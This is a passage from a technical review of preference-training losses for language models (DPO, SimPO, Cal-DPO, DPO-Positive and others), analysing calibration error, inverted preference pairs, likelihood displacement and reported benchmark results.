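| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 62.3% | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 43.4% | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 62.1% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.3% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 65.1% |

The Tulu model answers 62% of the questions correctly. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 0.195 means its average confidence is about 82%.

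Xiao and colleagues' sample can't establish their claim that poor calibration is a universal issue in preference-trained models. They chose the four models partly for their poor calibration, and left out Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests. They also list Vicuna as an RLHF model, although their appendix describes only fine-tuning on about 125,000 conversations shared by users. If that is all the training it had, preference training can't have caused its ECE of 0.142. They plot the Tulu model's calibration error at each stage of training, including before DPO. Their main results for the other models cover only the finished versions, so they don't show how much of the error came from preference training.

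To restore calibration, they fine-tuned each model on 3,000 questions from the same three datasets, computing the loss only on the correct letter. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning, though they call it calibration-aware fine-tuning. Adding an explicit penalty for calibration error made little difference at this stage, so they report results without it. ECE fell by 65% to 88%, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points. ECE also fell on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that they hadn't trained on, from a range of 0.085–0.133 across the models to 0.023–0.069.

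Fine-tuning's advantage over temperature scaling is less clear. Temperature scaling gave a slightly lower ECE for two of the four models on ARC-Challenge. When the researchers used 14 bins instead of 10, fine-tuning did better in only five of eight comparisons, and the fine-tuned Tulu model's ECE rose from 0.024 to 0.044. Differences of one or two hundredths between methods are therefore weak evidence that one calibrates better.

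### When calibration costs accuracy

Xiao and colleagues also ask when a model can regain calibration without becoming less accurate. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can have with an ECE of zero. Below the threshold, a model is in the "calibratable" regime, where it can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, perfect calibration is impossible by definition. They prove that if the threshold were 60%, there would be a model with an accuracy of 55% and a calibration error of at most 0.10, which is twice the distance to the threshold. They don't estimate the threshold for any real model or establish how it depends on the architecture and the training method.

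The definition of ECE doesn't create such a threshold by itself. A model that is right on 85% of questions and always gives its answer a confidence of 0.85 has a confidence ECE of zero. The same construction works at any accuracy above chance, although a constant confidence is useless for finding the wrong answers. If calibration and accuracy do conflict, the cause must be in what networks can learn, which the theorems don't cover.

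When Xiao and colleagues trained on the text of the questions as well as the answers, accuracy rose much further but conflicted with calibration, so they added a penalty for calibration error. The procedure sorts questions into bins by the model's confidence, computes the accuracy in each bin, and moves the model's confidence on those questions towards that accuracy. The resulting models had accuracies of 60% to 85% and expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.047 to 0.099.

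The penalty probably didn't help. With its weight set to zero, the Tulu model had an ECE of 0.088 and an accuracy of 89.6%. At the weight the researchers recommend, the ECE was 0.090 and the accuracy 83.4%. For OLMo 2 and Mistral, ECE also barely changed, and accuracy fell by 3 to 8 points. Only Vicuna became clearly better calibrated, and its accuracy dropped by 23 points. A much higher weight reduced ECE for most models, but accuracy then fell below 50%. The researchers don't report results for temperature scaling on the more accurate models, which would have taken less compute and should have been tried first.

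Even with the penalty, accuracy rose by a surprising 17 to 23 points on the three training datasets, but by only 2 to 8 points on ARC-Challenge. Most of what the models learned from 3,000 questions was evidently specific to those datasets, so these runs are weak evidence about a general trade-off.

### Three training methods on the same tasks

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) directly compares training methods. Xie, Liu and Yao trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO and DPO, using the same questions from seven benchmarks. On four benchmarks, the model picks from fixed options, and its confidence is the rescaled probability of its choice. On the other three, which cover maths problems and trivia, the model writes an answer and is then asked whether it is correct. Its confidence here is the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined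 probability of "Yes" and "No".

Besides ECE, they report AUROC, the chance that a randomly picked correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that confidence gives no information about correctness. The table shows averages over the seven benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
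| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Compared with the starting model, DPO improved calibration, cutting ECE by more than a quarter, but it lowered AUROC, making confidence somewhat less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The abstract's statement that GRPO and DPO "degraded confidence reliability" is therefore true of DPO's AUROC but not of its ECE. Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO did badly on both measures.

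Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to the rise in accuracy. If a model is almost certain of everything, its ECE is close to its error rate, so its ECE falls when it makes fewer mistakes. This explanation fits HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, where accuracy rose by 9.7 points and the ECE fell by 0.082. It doesn't fit the two trivia benchmarks, which account for more than a third of the average improvement in ECE even though accuracy fell slightly on both. The researchers also observe that training had moved the point at which the model's confidence jumps from near 0 to near 1.

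The confidence values behind these averages are extreme. On CommonsenseQA, the DPO model's least confident tenth of answers had an average confidence of 0.90 and an accuracy of 45%. In every other tenth, the average confidence rounded to 1.000, while accuracy ranged from 62% to 98%. After supervised fine-tuning, the least confident tenth had an average confidence of 0.46 and an accuracy of 46%. On trivia questions without supporting documents, the DPO model was overconfident on some answers and underconfident on others. The least confident 40% of its answers had a confidence of almost zero, although 14% to 27% of them were right.

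This matters when software acts on the model's confidence. Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up documents only if the model's confidence in its first answer is below a threshold. With the starting model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a search from 25% to only 31%, because few confidence values fell in that range. With the fine-tuned model, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%, so a developer can use the threshold to control how often the system searches.

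The DPO result is weak evidence about ordinary preference training, mainly because of how Xie and colleagues made the rejected responses. On tasks with fixed labels, the rejected response was a random wrong label. On the maths and trivia tasks, it was an empty string, except in the yes-or-no questions about the model's own answers, which had a meaningful alternative. A model can learn to prefer any answer over an empty string without learning anything about correctness. Typical preference data has two complete answers, which may both be right or both be wrong.

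Another limitation is that, according to Xie and colleagues, Qwen3-4B had already gone through reinforcement learning with GRPO, and its confidence was already extreme before DPO. The experiment shows that DPO didn't undo this. Testing whether DPO causes extreme confidence would have required applying it to a well-calibrated model, such as the researchers' own fine-tuned one. The DPO runs also used half as many examples per step, because each example contains two responses.

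Xie and colleagues also measured four other released models, whose average ECEs ranged from 0.111 to 0.256. GLM-4-9B averaged just 0.041 on the four benchmarks with fixed options. This result and Xiao and colleagues' tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B show that a released chat model can have fairly well-calibrated answer probabilities, at least on this kind of question.

### How calibrated preferences can produce overconfident answers

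Both groups offer an explanation for overconfidence after DPO. Xie and colleagues point out that DPO fits the probabilities of preferences, whereas supervised fine-tuning fits the probabilities of answers. Xiao and colleagues suggest that "preference collapse", in which a model favours one response more strongly than raters do, carries over to multiple-choice options.

The formula for DPO's ideal solution shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model can't tell apart a group of questions, each with options A and B. A is correct in 70% of cases and B in the other 30%, and the correct option is always the chosen response. Perfect preference calibration then requires a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. At a beta of 0.05, the value that Xie and colleagues used, A's lead over B in log probability must therefore grow by 0.85/0.05 = 17.

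If the reference model gave both options the same probability, A ends up about 23 million times as probable as B. The implied preference probability is correct at 0.70, but the model's confidence in A is nearly 1 and it is wrong 30% of the time, so its answer calibration error on these questions is 0.30. The implied preference probability and the model's confidence would match only at a beta of 1, far above the values developers normally use.

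The problem remains even if the reference model is well calibrated. If it already gives A a probability of 0.7, the same margin adds another 17 to A's lead. Keeping the answer probabilities unchanged would require a margin of zero, which implies a preference probability of 0.5. In this example, DPO can improve preference calibration only by making answer calibration worse.

Real training often stops before it reaches the ideal solution, and a network can't adjust every group of questions separately. The calculation also doesn't predict how training on long chat responses will affect the probabilities of answer letters. But it shows that overconfident answers can result from fitting preferences correctly, without overfitting or noisy labels.

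### Confidence stated in words

A chat model can also state its confidence as a number in its reply, which is the only kind of confidence most users can see. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10. On CommonsenseQA, the DPO version of Tulu 2 gave mostly high ratings, while the version before DPO used more of the scale.

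To find the cause of miscalibration, researchers added a confidence rating to the end of responses from RewardBench. They compared two copies of each response, one with a random rating from 7 to 10 and the other with one from 0 to 3. Only the number differed between the copies, so the comparison isolated the effect of this surface feature. The implicit reward of Tulu 2 DPO favoured the high rating for both chosen and rejected responses. Explicit reward models had the same bias.

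For a model trained by reinforcement learning, a biased reward model is a plausible cause of overconfidence. For DPO, the test is closer to another way of measuring the shift towards overconfidence. The two copies share all their text up to the rating, so the shared part cancels in the reward margin, leaving beta times the change in how strongly the model favours a high number over a low one after that text. A positive margin therefore means that DPO made high ratings relatively more likely, but it doesn't show which feature of the training data had this effect.

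Higher ratings also don't have to mean a higher calibration error. Leng and colleagues measured the ECE of stated confidence on six datasets, using a Mistral 7B model before and after DPO. They then continued training the DPO model in two ways, with ordinary DPO on further data or with their own method, CDPO. The averages over the six datasets are:

| Model | ECE, direct answers | ECE with step-by-step reasoning |
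|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.396 | 0.342 |
| After DPO | 0.395 | 0.329 |
| Further ordinary DPO | 0.325 | 0.241 |
| CDPO | 0.264 | 0.184 |

The original DPO training barely changed average ECE, with increases in six of the twelve comparisons and decreases in the other six. Leng and colleagues write that reinforcement learning with PPO worsened calibration, but on Llama 3 8B it lowered ECE in nine of twelve comparisons, often because accuracy improved. Their evidence that ratings shifted upwards is better than their evidence that preference training increases calibration error.

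Stated confidence was poor from the start. When the DPO model answered maths problems without reasoning first, it was right 9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.87, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% nearly every time. Its ratings also barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.63 across all datasets, with or without reasoning first.

CDPO adds two comparisons to the DPO loss. Write $r$ for the implicit reward, and $y^{\text{high}}$ and $y^{\text{low}}$ for a response followed by a high or a low rating:

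$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - w\Big[\log\sigma\big(r(y_w^{\text{high}}) - r(y_w^{\text{low}})\big) + \log\sigma\big(r(y_l^{\text{low}}) - r(y_l^{\text{high}})\big)\Big]$$

The constant $w$ weights the new terms, which reward the model for attaching high ratings to chosen responses and low ratings to rejected ones. The method uses existing preference pairs and random ratings, so it needs no information about which answers are correct.

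CDPO had the lowest ECE on most datasets and raised the AUROC to as much as 0.76. Scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard didn't get worse. But further ordinary DPO, on data without confidence ratings, produced more than half of the same improvement in average ECE. On SciQ, a set of science questions, CDPO did worse than this control with both ways of answering, and worse than the original DPO model with direct answers.

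The new terms also can't teach the model what accuracy each confidence rating should correspond to. A chosen response only has to be better than the rejected one, so it may still be wrong, and the terms treat a rating of 7 the same as a rating of 10. CDPO does encourage the model to use low ratings, which helps if it previously gave near-certain ratings to everything. But for answers rated 7 to be correct 70% of the time, the training would need to use how often answers are correct.

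### Inversion and calibration error in the same models

Xiao and colleagues appear to have measured both inversion and calibration error in their four models. To check that fine-tuning to restore calibration hadn't undone the preference training, they compared the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses on UltraFeedback. They call the result a win rate, but by their definition it is ranking accuracy with summed log probabilities. They used the version of fine-tuning that computes the loss only on the answer letter.

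| Model | Ranking accuracy before fine-tuning | Ranking accuracy after fine-tuning | Reduction in ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Tulu 8B | 73.0% | 74.6% | 88% |
| Vicuna 7B | 22.7% | 22.8% | 73% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 74.9% | 75.9% | 65% |
| Mistral 7B | 70.7% | 71.2% | 68% |

Vicuna had by far the most inverted pairs, at 77%, but the lowest ECE of the four models before fine-tuning. Among the other three, those with fewer inverted pairs were slightly better calibrated, but three models are far too few to establish a trend. Comparing each model with itself before and after fine-tuning is more informative. Fine-tuning removed most of the calibration error but changed ranking accuracy by less than two points, so the inverted pairs and the overconfident answer probabilities evidently had different causes.

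It is not entirely clear what the win rate measures. The paper defines it twice in terms of the probabilities of whole responses, once with a formula. But its discussion of the results describes a test in which the model sees both responses and selects the better one. The three DPO models also score much higher than the 42% that Chen and colleagues found for Zephyr and Tulu 2 on AlpacaFarm, although that study used different pairs. The formula is more explicit and probably correct. If the models selected responses instead, the table contains no information about inversion.

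If the scores are ranking accuracies, they also create a problem for the account of preference collapse. Collapse means the chosen response's share of the pair's total probability exceeds the share of raters who prefer it. In an inverted pair, the chosen response has less than half of that total. Each DPO model inverted at least a quarter of the UltraFeedback pairs, so it can't have collapsed onto the chosen response in those pairs.

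Models with the same number of inverted pairs can have different expected calibration errors (ECE). Suppose two models answer 100 questions with two options each, and both pick the right option 75 times. If the correct option is the chosen response, both have 25 inverted pairs. One model always gives its pick a probability of 0.75 and has an ECE of zero. The other always gives its pick 0.99 and has an ECE of 0.24. Models with the same ECE can also have different numbers of inverted pairs. A third model that is right 60 times and always gives its pick 0.60 has an ECE of zero, like the first, but has 40 inverted pairs.

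The connection between ranking and calibration is even weaker for long responses, because length and wording affect which response the model gives higher probability, and raters may have preferred one of two factually correct responses for its tone. A model could give the rejected response higher probability in every chat pair and still give well-calibrated probabilities to the answer letters A to D on multiple-choice questions.

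## Experiments with altered training losses

If inverted pairs or likelihood displacement make a model worse, a loss that reduces the harmful one should make it better. Researchers have proposed many alternatives to the DPO loss and usually compare them with ordinary DPO, so these comparisons also serve as tests of whether either problem does harm. Most of these tests are imperfect because a new loss rarely changes only one thing.

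### Scaling the influence of the reference model

A pair can have a low DPO loss while inverted because the margin, $\beta(d + c)$, includes the reference model's gap $c$ in favour of the rejected response. Chen and colleagues multiplied this gap by a constant $\gamma$:

$$\mathcal{L}_\gamma = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(d + \gamma c)\big)$$

Ordinary DPO has a $\gamma$ of 1. Setting $\gamma$ to 0 removes the reference model from the loss. The loss is then at most 0.69 if and only if the chosen response is at least as probable as the rejected one. The table gives an example for a pair with $c = 20$ and a beta of 0.1, where 70% of raters prefer the chosen response.

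| $\gamma$ | Loss at the first step | Weight in the gradient at the first step | Loss needed for the right order | Chosen response's lead at the ideal solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.13 | 0.88 | 0.69 | +8.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 0.73 | 0.31 | −1.5 |
| 1 (DPO) | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.127 | −11.5 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.049 | −21.5 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.018 | −31.5 |

When $\gamma$ is 0, inverted pairs get the most weight at the start of training, and the ideal model orders every pair as most raters would. Unlike ordinary DPO, this loss optimises ranking accuracy. When $\gamma$ is 2, the ideal model would put the chosen response even further behind the rejected one than the reference model did, although most raters prefer the chosen one.

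Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF with nine values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 2 and kept the best model from each run. They measured each model's ranking accuracy and had GPT-4 judge 500 responses to prompts from the training data to calculate its win rate. When $\gamma$ was 1.25 or higher, ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction. Among models whose weights ended up further from the starting point, those with higher ranking accuracy tended to have lower win rates.

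The same thing happened within a single epoch of ordinary DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate both rose at first, then the win rate fell while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test data was still falling then, so this wasn't overfitting in the usual sense. Chen and colleagues speculate that increasing the margin too much damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pre-training.

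This is good evidence that ranking more pairs correctly doesn't by itself improve a model's text. It is weaker evidence about why, because lowering $\gamma$ also removes the pull towards the reference model, which may have kept the output good. The experiment also used only one model and one dataset, and a win rate from 500 responses has a standard error of about two percentage points.

Length may also be part of the reason. Chosen responses are usually longer, which tends to lower their summed log probabilities, so a model can improve its ranking accuracy by making long responses more probable in general.

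### SimPO

SimPO, the loss that Meng and colleagues proposed, drops the reference model too, but it improved win rates. It compares average log probabilities per token instead of sums:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,\ell_\theta(y_w) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,\ell_\theta(y_l) - \mu\right)$$

The constant $\mu$ is a target margin (Meng and colleagues call it gamma, but it is unrelated to the $\gamma$ above). To bring the loss below 0.69, the chosen response's average log probability must exceed the rejected one's by more than $\mu/\beta$. In one of their settings, $\beta$ was 2 and $\mu$ was 1.6, so the required lead was 0.8 per token. The example pair from the beginning had averages of −1.0 and −1.25 under the assumed lengths, a lead of 0.25. The pair is correctly ordered by SimPO's measure, but training would continue to push the two responses apart.

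SimPO's reward is the average log probability times a constant, so its reward accuracy equals its length-normalised ranking accuracy. This rules out the mismatch that affected about half of the pairs under DPO. Displacement can still occur, because lowering the average log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged.

Meng and colleagues compared the losses on two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, a base model that they had fine-tuned on chat dialogues and a released chat model. SimPO's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 3.8 to 6.4 points higher than DPO's, and its win rate on Arena-Hard was 1.2 to 7.5 points higher. SimPO's rewards also agreed with the preference labels on held-out pairs more often than DPO's did.

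Better labels helped at least as much as switching the loss from DPO to SimPO. When Meng and colleagues used a stronger reward model to pick the chosen and rejected responses for the Llama 3 chat model, DPO's length-controlled win rate rose from 40.3% to 48.2%. With the new labels, SimPO reached 53.7%, but both methods won 47.5% of the time without the length correction.

SimPO differs from DPO by removing the reference model, normalising by length and adding a target margin. Meng and colleagues tested several combinations of these changes. Each cell gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, then the win rate on Arena-Hard.

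| Loss | Mistral, fine-tuned base model | Mistral, released chat model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% / 10.4% | 26.8% / 16.3% |
| DPO with length normalisation | 21.0% / 15.2% | 21.7% / 15.6% |
| DPO with target margin | 15.2% / 10.3% | 23.0% / 14.7% |
| SimPO | 21.5% / 16.6% | 32.1% / 21.0% |
| SimPO without target margin | 16.8% / 11.7% | 30.9% / 20.5% |
| SimPO without length normalisation | 11.9% / 9.4% | 19.1% / 16.3% |

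The loss in the last row differs from Chen and colleagues' loss with a $\gamma$ of 0 mainly in its target margin. It directly targets the order of the summed log probabilities, and on AlpacaEval 2 it did worse than DPO from both starting points. According to Meng and colleagues, the model produced long and repetitive text. It also learned little from pairs in which the chosen response was shorter, where its reward margin was negative. On held-out data, the correlation between a response's length and its average log probability was 0.82, compared with 0.34 for SimPO.

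This suggests that length caused at least part of the fall in win rates that Chen and colleagues saw. They measured ranking accuracy mostly on pairs whose order depends heavily on length, and a loss that forces the model to match that order teaches it about length as well as quality.

The best test of whether correcting likelihoods helps is to compare length-normalised DPO with SimPO without its target margin. Both divide by length and neither has a target margin, so the main difference is that only DPO uses a reference model. DPO rewards a change in average log probability relative to that model, while SimPO rewards giving the chosen response a higher average log probability than the rejected one. If inversion were an important cause of bad output, SimPO should win consistently. On AlpacaEval 2, it lost by 4.2 points when training started from the fine-tuned base model but won by 9.2 points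 when training started from the released chat model. Arena-Hard had the same winner in each case.

These results don't support the idea that giving chosen responses higher likelihood than rejected ones helps in general. The preference data may explain the difference between the chat and base models. For the chat model, Meng and colleagues sampled both responses from the model itself, and the chosen and rejected responses had similar lengths. For the base model, they used the original UltraFeedback pairs, which have a strong length bias. The reference model partly corrects for length because it also gives long responses low log probabilities. This correction would matter most where lengths differ.

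Meng and colleagues got a result similar to Chen and colleagues' when they raised SimPO's target margin. The share of held-out pairs ranked correctly kept increasing, while the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose and then fell. The average log probability of the chosen responses fell as the margin increased, even over the range where the win rate was rising. Meng and colleagues suspect a trade-off between fitting the rewards and keeping likelihoods well calibrated, though they don't use "calibrated" to mean that probabilities match observed frequencies.

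### Losses that hold up the chosen response

SimPO did not prevent the loss of mathematical ability that often follows preference training. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the Llama 3 chat model's score fell from 68.7% to 49.8% with DPO and to 50.7% with SimPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that displacement may be responsible. Right and wrong answers to a maths problem can differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", so lowering the probability of the wrong answer can easily lower that of the right one too.

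Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive in 2024 to deal with such pairs. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big(\Delta_w - \Delta_l - \lambda \max(0, -\Delta_w)\big)\Big)$$

In the example pair, the chosen response's log probability fell by 10 and the rejected one's by 25, which gave a DPO loss of 0.20. With a $\lambda$ of 5, the penalty is 50, so the number inside the logistic function becomes 0.1 × (15 − 50) = −3.5 and the loss rises to 3.53. Training would have to raise the chosen response's log probability again before it could make progress on this pair.

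If the chosen response has gained probability, DPO-Positive's penalty is zero and the loss is ordinary DPO. The method therefore targets displacement but not inversion. For example, if the chosen response's log-probability rises from −120 to −115 while the rejected response's falls from −100 to −110, there is no penalty, although the rejected response is still more probable.

A simpler approach adds the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the chosen response, $-\lambda\,\ell_\theta(y_w)$, to the training loss. This term pushes the response's probability up even when it is already above the reference model's.

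Meng and colleagues added a likelihood term to SimPO, using the same starting model and the stronger labels. Accuracy on GSM8K, a maths benchmark, rose from 55.7% to 64.1%, but the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, fell substantially, from 53.7% to 41.4%. This is the best-controlled test of a likelihood term available, because nothing else in the loss changed.

The other losses they used for training on the same data fit this pattern. Some only compare the two responses with each other. Others also act on the chosen response by itself, either through a likelihood term (ORPO, RRHF, CPO and SLiC-HF) or by comparing each response's reward with a common baseline (KTO). R-DPO is DPO with Park and colleagues' length term.

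| Loss | Pushes on the chosen response by itself | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | – | 26.0% | 68.7% |
| SimPO | no | 53.7% | 55.7% |
| DPO | no | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| R-DPO | no | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| IPO | no | 46.8% | 56.3% |
| SimPO with likelihood term | yes | 41.4% | 64.1% |
| ORPO | yes | 38.1% | 66.7% |
| RRHF | yes | 37.9% | 58.7% |
| CPO | yes | 34.1% | 67.8% |
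| KTO | yes | 34.1% | 66.4% |
| SLiC-HF | yes | 33.9% | 68.2% |

On the two benchmarks, every loss that acts on the chosen response by itself kept more of the model's mathematical ability and improved its chat performance less than any loss that doesn't.

Supporting the chosen response may protect correct solutions from displacement, as Meng and colleagues suggest. Or these losses may simply have changed the model less, so that it kept more of its old ability but learned less from the preferences.

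Another of their experiments supports the second reading. They trained the same Llama 3 model with SimPO at three learning rates and tested maths with a different version of GSM8K, on which the starting model scored 78.5%. Accuracy fell to 57.4% at the original rate but only to 77.0% at half that rate, where the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 44.6%. The smaller learning rate preserved maths accuracy at least as well as the likelihood term did and gave a slightly better chat result, without treating the chosen response specially.

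Maths accuracy doesn't always drop. Gemma 2 9B started at 87.4% on the same version of the test and scored 88.5% after DPO and 88.0% after SimPO. Including a likelihood term in the loss doesn't always prevent a drop, though. RRHF has such a term, but when Meng and colleagues used it to train the fine-tuned Mistral base model, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 28.1% to 4.8%.

### Results for DPO-Positive

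In *Cal-DPO*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) compared their loss of the same name with DPO-Positive and with a version of DPO that adds a likelihood term. (This is a different group from the Xiao and colleagues who measured calibration on multiple-choice tests.) They trained Pythia 2.8B on the TL;DR summaries and on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dialogues. They then used GPT-4 to compare the trained model's output with text from the starting model and with the chosen responses in the data.

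| Loss | Summaries, against starting model | Summaries, against chosen | Dialogue, against starting model | Dialogue, against chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 71.2% | 57.6% | 69.3% | 59.4% |
| DPO-Positive | 73.0% | 58.8% | 68.8% | 57.9% |
| DPO with likelihood term | 69.4% | 55.3% | 65.3% | 55.3% |
| Cal-DPO | 75.6% | 59.4% | 73.5% | 64.6% |

DPO-Positive was slightly better than DPO on summaries and slightly worse on dialogue, but no difference exceeded two points. The likelihood term lowered the win rate in all four comparisons. If displacement were doing much harm on these tasks, both methods should have helped.

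DPO with a likelihood term and DPO-Positive did slightly better than DPO on a task with a known reward, where GPT-2 Large had to continue film reviews in a positive tone and a classifier scored the result. DPO earned a reward of 0.617, DPO with a likelihood term 0.627 and DPO-Positive 0.632. The starting model scored 0.539, so these differences are small compared with the gain from preference training.

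### What Cal-DPO calibrates

The "Cal" in Cal-DPO stands for "calibrated", but in yet another sense of the word. Xiao and colleagues call an implicit reward calibrated if its actual value, and not just its difference from another reward, matches the true reward. In the notation used so far, the condition for every response is

$$\Delta(y) = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}$$

This fixes the level that the DPO loss leaves open.

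The condition leaves out a term from the exact solution of the RLHF problem, in which the change in log probability is $r(x,y)/\beta - \log Z(x)$. The missing term, $\log Z(x)$, depends on how good the other possible responses are, so a chosen response that is better than the rejected one but worse than the model's usual responses should lose probability. For example, suppose the chosen response has a true reward of 1 and nearly everything else the reference model would produce has a reward of 2. With a beta of 0.1, $\log Z(x)$ is about 20, so the ideal model lowers the chosen response's log probability by about 10.

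One can remove the missing term by choosing the zero point of the rewards for each prompt, but that requires knowing how good the other responses are. Preference pairs don't contain this information. Xiao and colleagues therefore give every chosen response a reward of 1/2 and every rejected one −1/2, which assumes that the chosen response deserves to gain. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Cal-DPO}} = -\log\sigma(\Delta_w - \Delta_l) + \Big(\Delta_w - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 + \Big(\Delta_l + \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2$$

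With a beta of 0.1, the squared terms are lowest when the chosen response gains 5 in log probability and the rejected one loses 5. They also dominate the loss. At the first step they add up to 50, compared with 0.69 for the term that compares the two responses, and their gradient with respect to each response's log probability is 20 times as large. Cal-DPO at this beta is therefore close to a regression towards two fixed targets. IPO is similar but sets only one target, for the difference between the two changes in log probability.

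A model that reaches both targets avoids displacement but can still give the rejected response a higher probability than the chosen one. If the log-probabilities under the reference model are −120 for the chosen response and −100 for the rejected one, the targets are −115 and −105. The rejected response remains more probable whenever its log-probability under the reference model exceeds that of the chosen response by more than about $1/\beta$, which is 10 here.

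This kind of calibration also doesn't produce accurate preference probabilities. With the two targets, DPO's formula would give every pair a margin of 1 and an implied probability of 0.73, whether raters were unanimous or almost evenly split. Xiao and colleagues' comparison term omits beta, so on its scale the same targets imply a conflicting probability of 0.99995 for the same preference.

The Cal-DPO paper also proves that minimising its loss lowers an upper bound on the RLHF objective. The proof uses a version of the loss with true rewards instead of the fixed values 1/2 and −1/2, and with responses sampled from the reference model, so it doesn't show that the practical version finds the best model.

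### Cal-DPO's results on reasoning

Cal-DPO had its intended effect in training. On UltraFeedback and TL;DR, the implicit reward of the chosen responses kept rising and stayed positive with Cal-DPO, while with DPO it fell below zero. Xiao and colleagues then tested the models trained on UltraFeedback on several reasoning benchmarks. On GSM8K, the starting model scored 28.1%, the DPO model 21.8% and the Cal-DPO model 34.9%.

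That is a gain of 13 points over DPO on the kind of task where displacement should matter most. However, the GSM8K scores for the starting model, DPO, IPO, CPO and SLiC match Meng and colleagues' scores for the fine-tuned Mistral base model to two decimal places, as do the scores on the ARC science questions. Xiao and colleagues probably took these numbers from the earlier paper or tested its released models. If so, they didn't train DPO and Cal-DPO side by side, and other differences in training may have contributed to the gain. Meng and colleagues' table also includes KTO at 38.5% and ORPO at 42.2%, both higher than Cal-DPO.

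Some of the reported improvements are also smaller than they sound. Xiao and colleagues report a 12.5% relative gain over the best other method on MATH, a harder set of problems, but their method scored 2.42% and the other 2.15%. The gain was larger on IFEval, which tests whether models follow precise instructions. Their method scored 21.7% there, and the best other method scored 13.3%.

Adding the squared terms to IPO comes closer to isolating the effect of displacement. IPO already limits how far apart the two responses can move, so the extra terms mainly fix the level of each response, though they also raise the target for the difference from 5 to about 6.7 at a beta of 0.1. Xiao and colleagues report that this version did better than ordinary IPO on the HH-RLHF dialogues. In their experiments, supporting the chosen response helped when the loss also set a limit for the rejected one, but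 adding only a likelihood term to DPO made dialogue worse.

That contrast may come more from how the losses treat the rejected response than from how they treat the chosen one. DPO with a likelihood term can keep lowering the rejected response's probability indefinitely. Cal-DPO stops lowering it at the target, which also prevents the long late decline seen in Zephyr beta's training. Testing a version that limited only the rejected response would show which part is responsible.

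### A different penalty for moving away from the reference model

Most of these losses add something to DPO to control the chosen response. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, instead change the penalty in the RLHF problem from which DPO is derived. Write $t$ for a response's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference model. A general penalty has the form

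$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, f(t_y)$$

where $f$ is a function with $f(1) = 0$. The Kullback-Leibler divergence uses $f(t) = t \log t$. For other suitable functions, the same derivation gives a loss in which $\beta f'(t)$, with $f'$ the slope of $f$, takes the place of DPO's implicit reward.

Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, meaning that its curve never bends downwards. Pipano and colleagues prove that convexity isn't necessary. If $f$ is smooth and its slope has a limit as $t$ approaches zero, the derivation works exactly when that limit is minus infinity. This condition ensures that the ideal model never gives a response a probability of zero.

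They then show that the resulting loss can also be derived from a problem in which the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset, so nothing prevents the model from moving probability to responses outside it. If at least one of those has a reward as high as any in the dataset, the ideal model lowers each dataset response to at most the value of $t$ where $f$ is smallest, provided this value is no greater than 1.

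For the Kullback-Leibler divergence, that value is $1/e$, or about 0.37, so each response in the dataset loses at least 1 in log probability. This gives a reason to expect displacement from DPO, but a loss of 1 is much smaller than the average loss of 45 for Zephyr beta's chosen responses. The result also describes only one of the problems that lead to the DPO loss. Training minimises the loss, and many other models would minimise it equally well.

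Pipano and colleagues recommend functions whose lowest point is at 1 or above, for which this argument no longer predicts a fall. Their choice is $f(t) = (\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at exactly 1. The implicit reward in the resulting loss, SquaredPO, is

$$\beta\,\frac{\log t}{t} = \beta\,\Delta\,e^{-\Delta}$$

The extra factor $e^{-\Delta}$ acts like a beta that grows as the response loses probability. With a beta of 0.1, the rewards compare with DPO's as follows:

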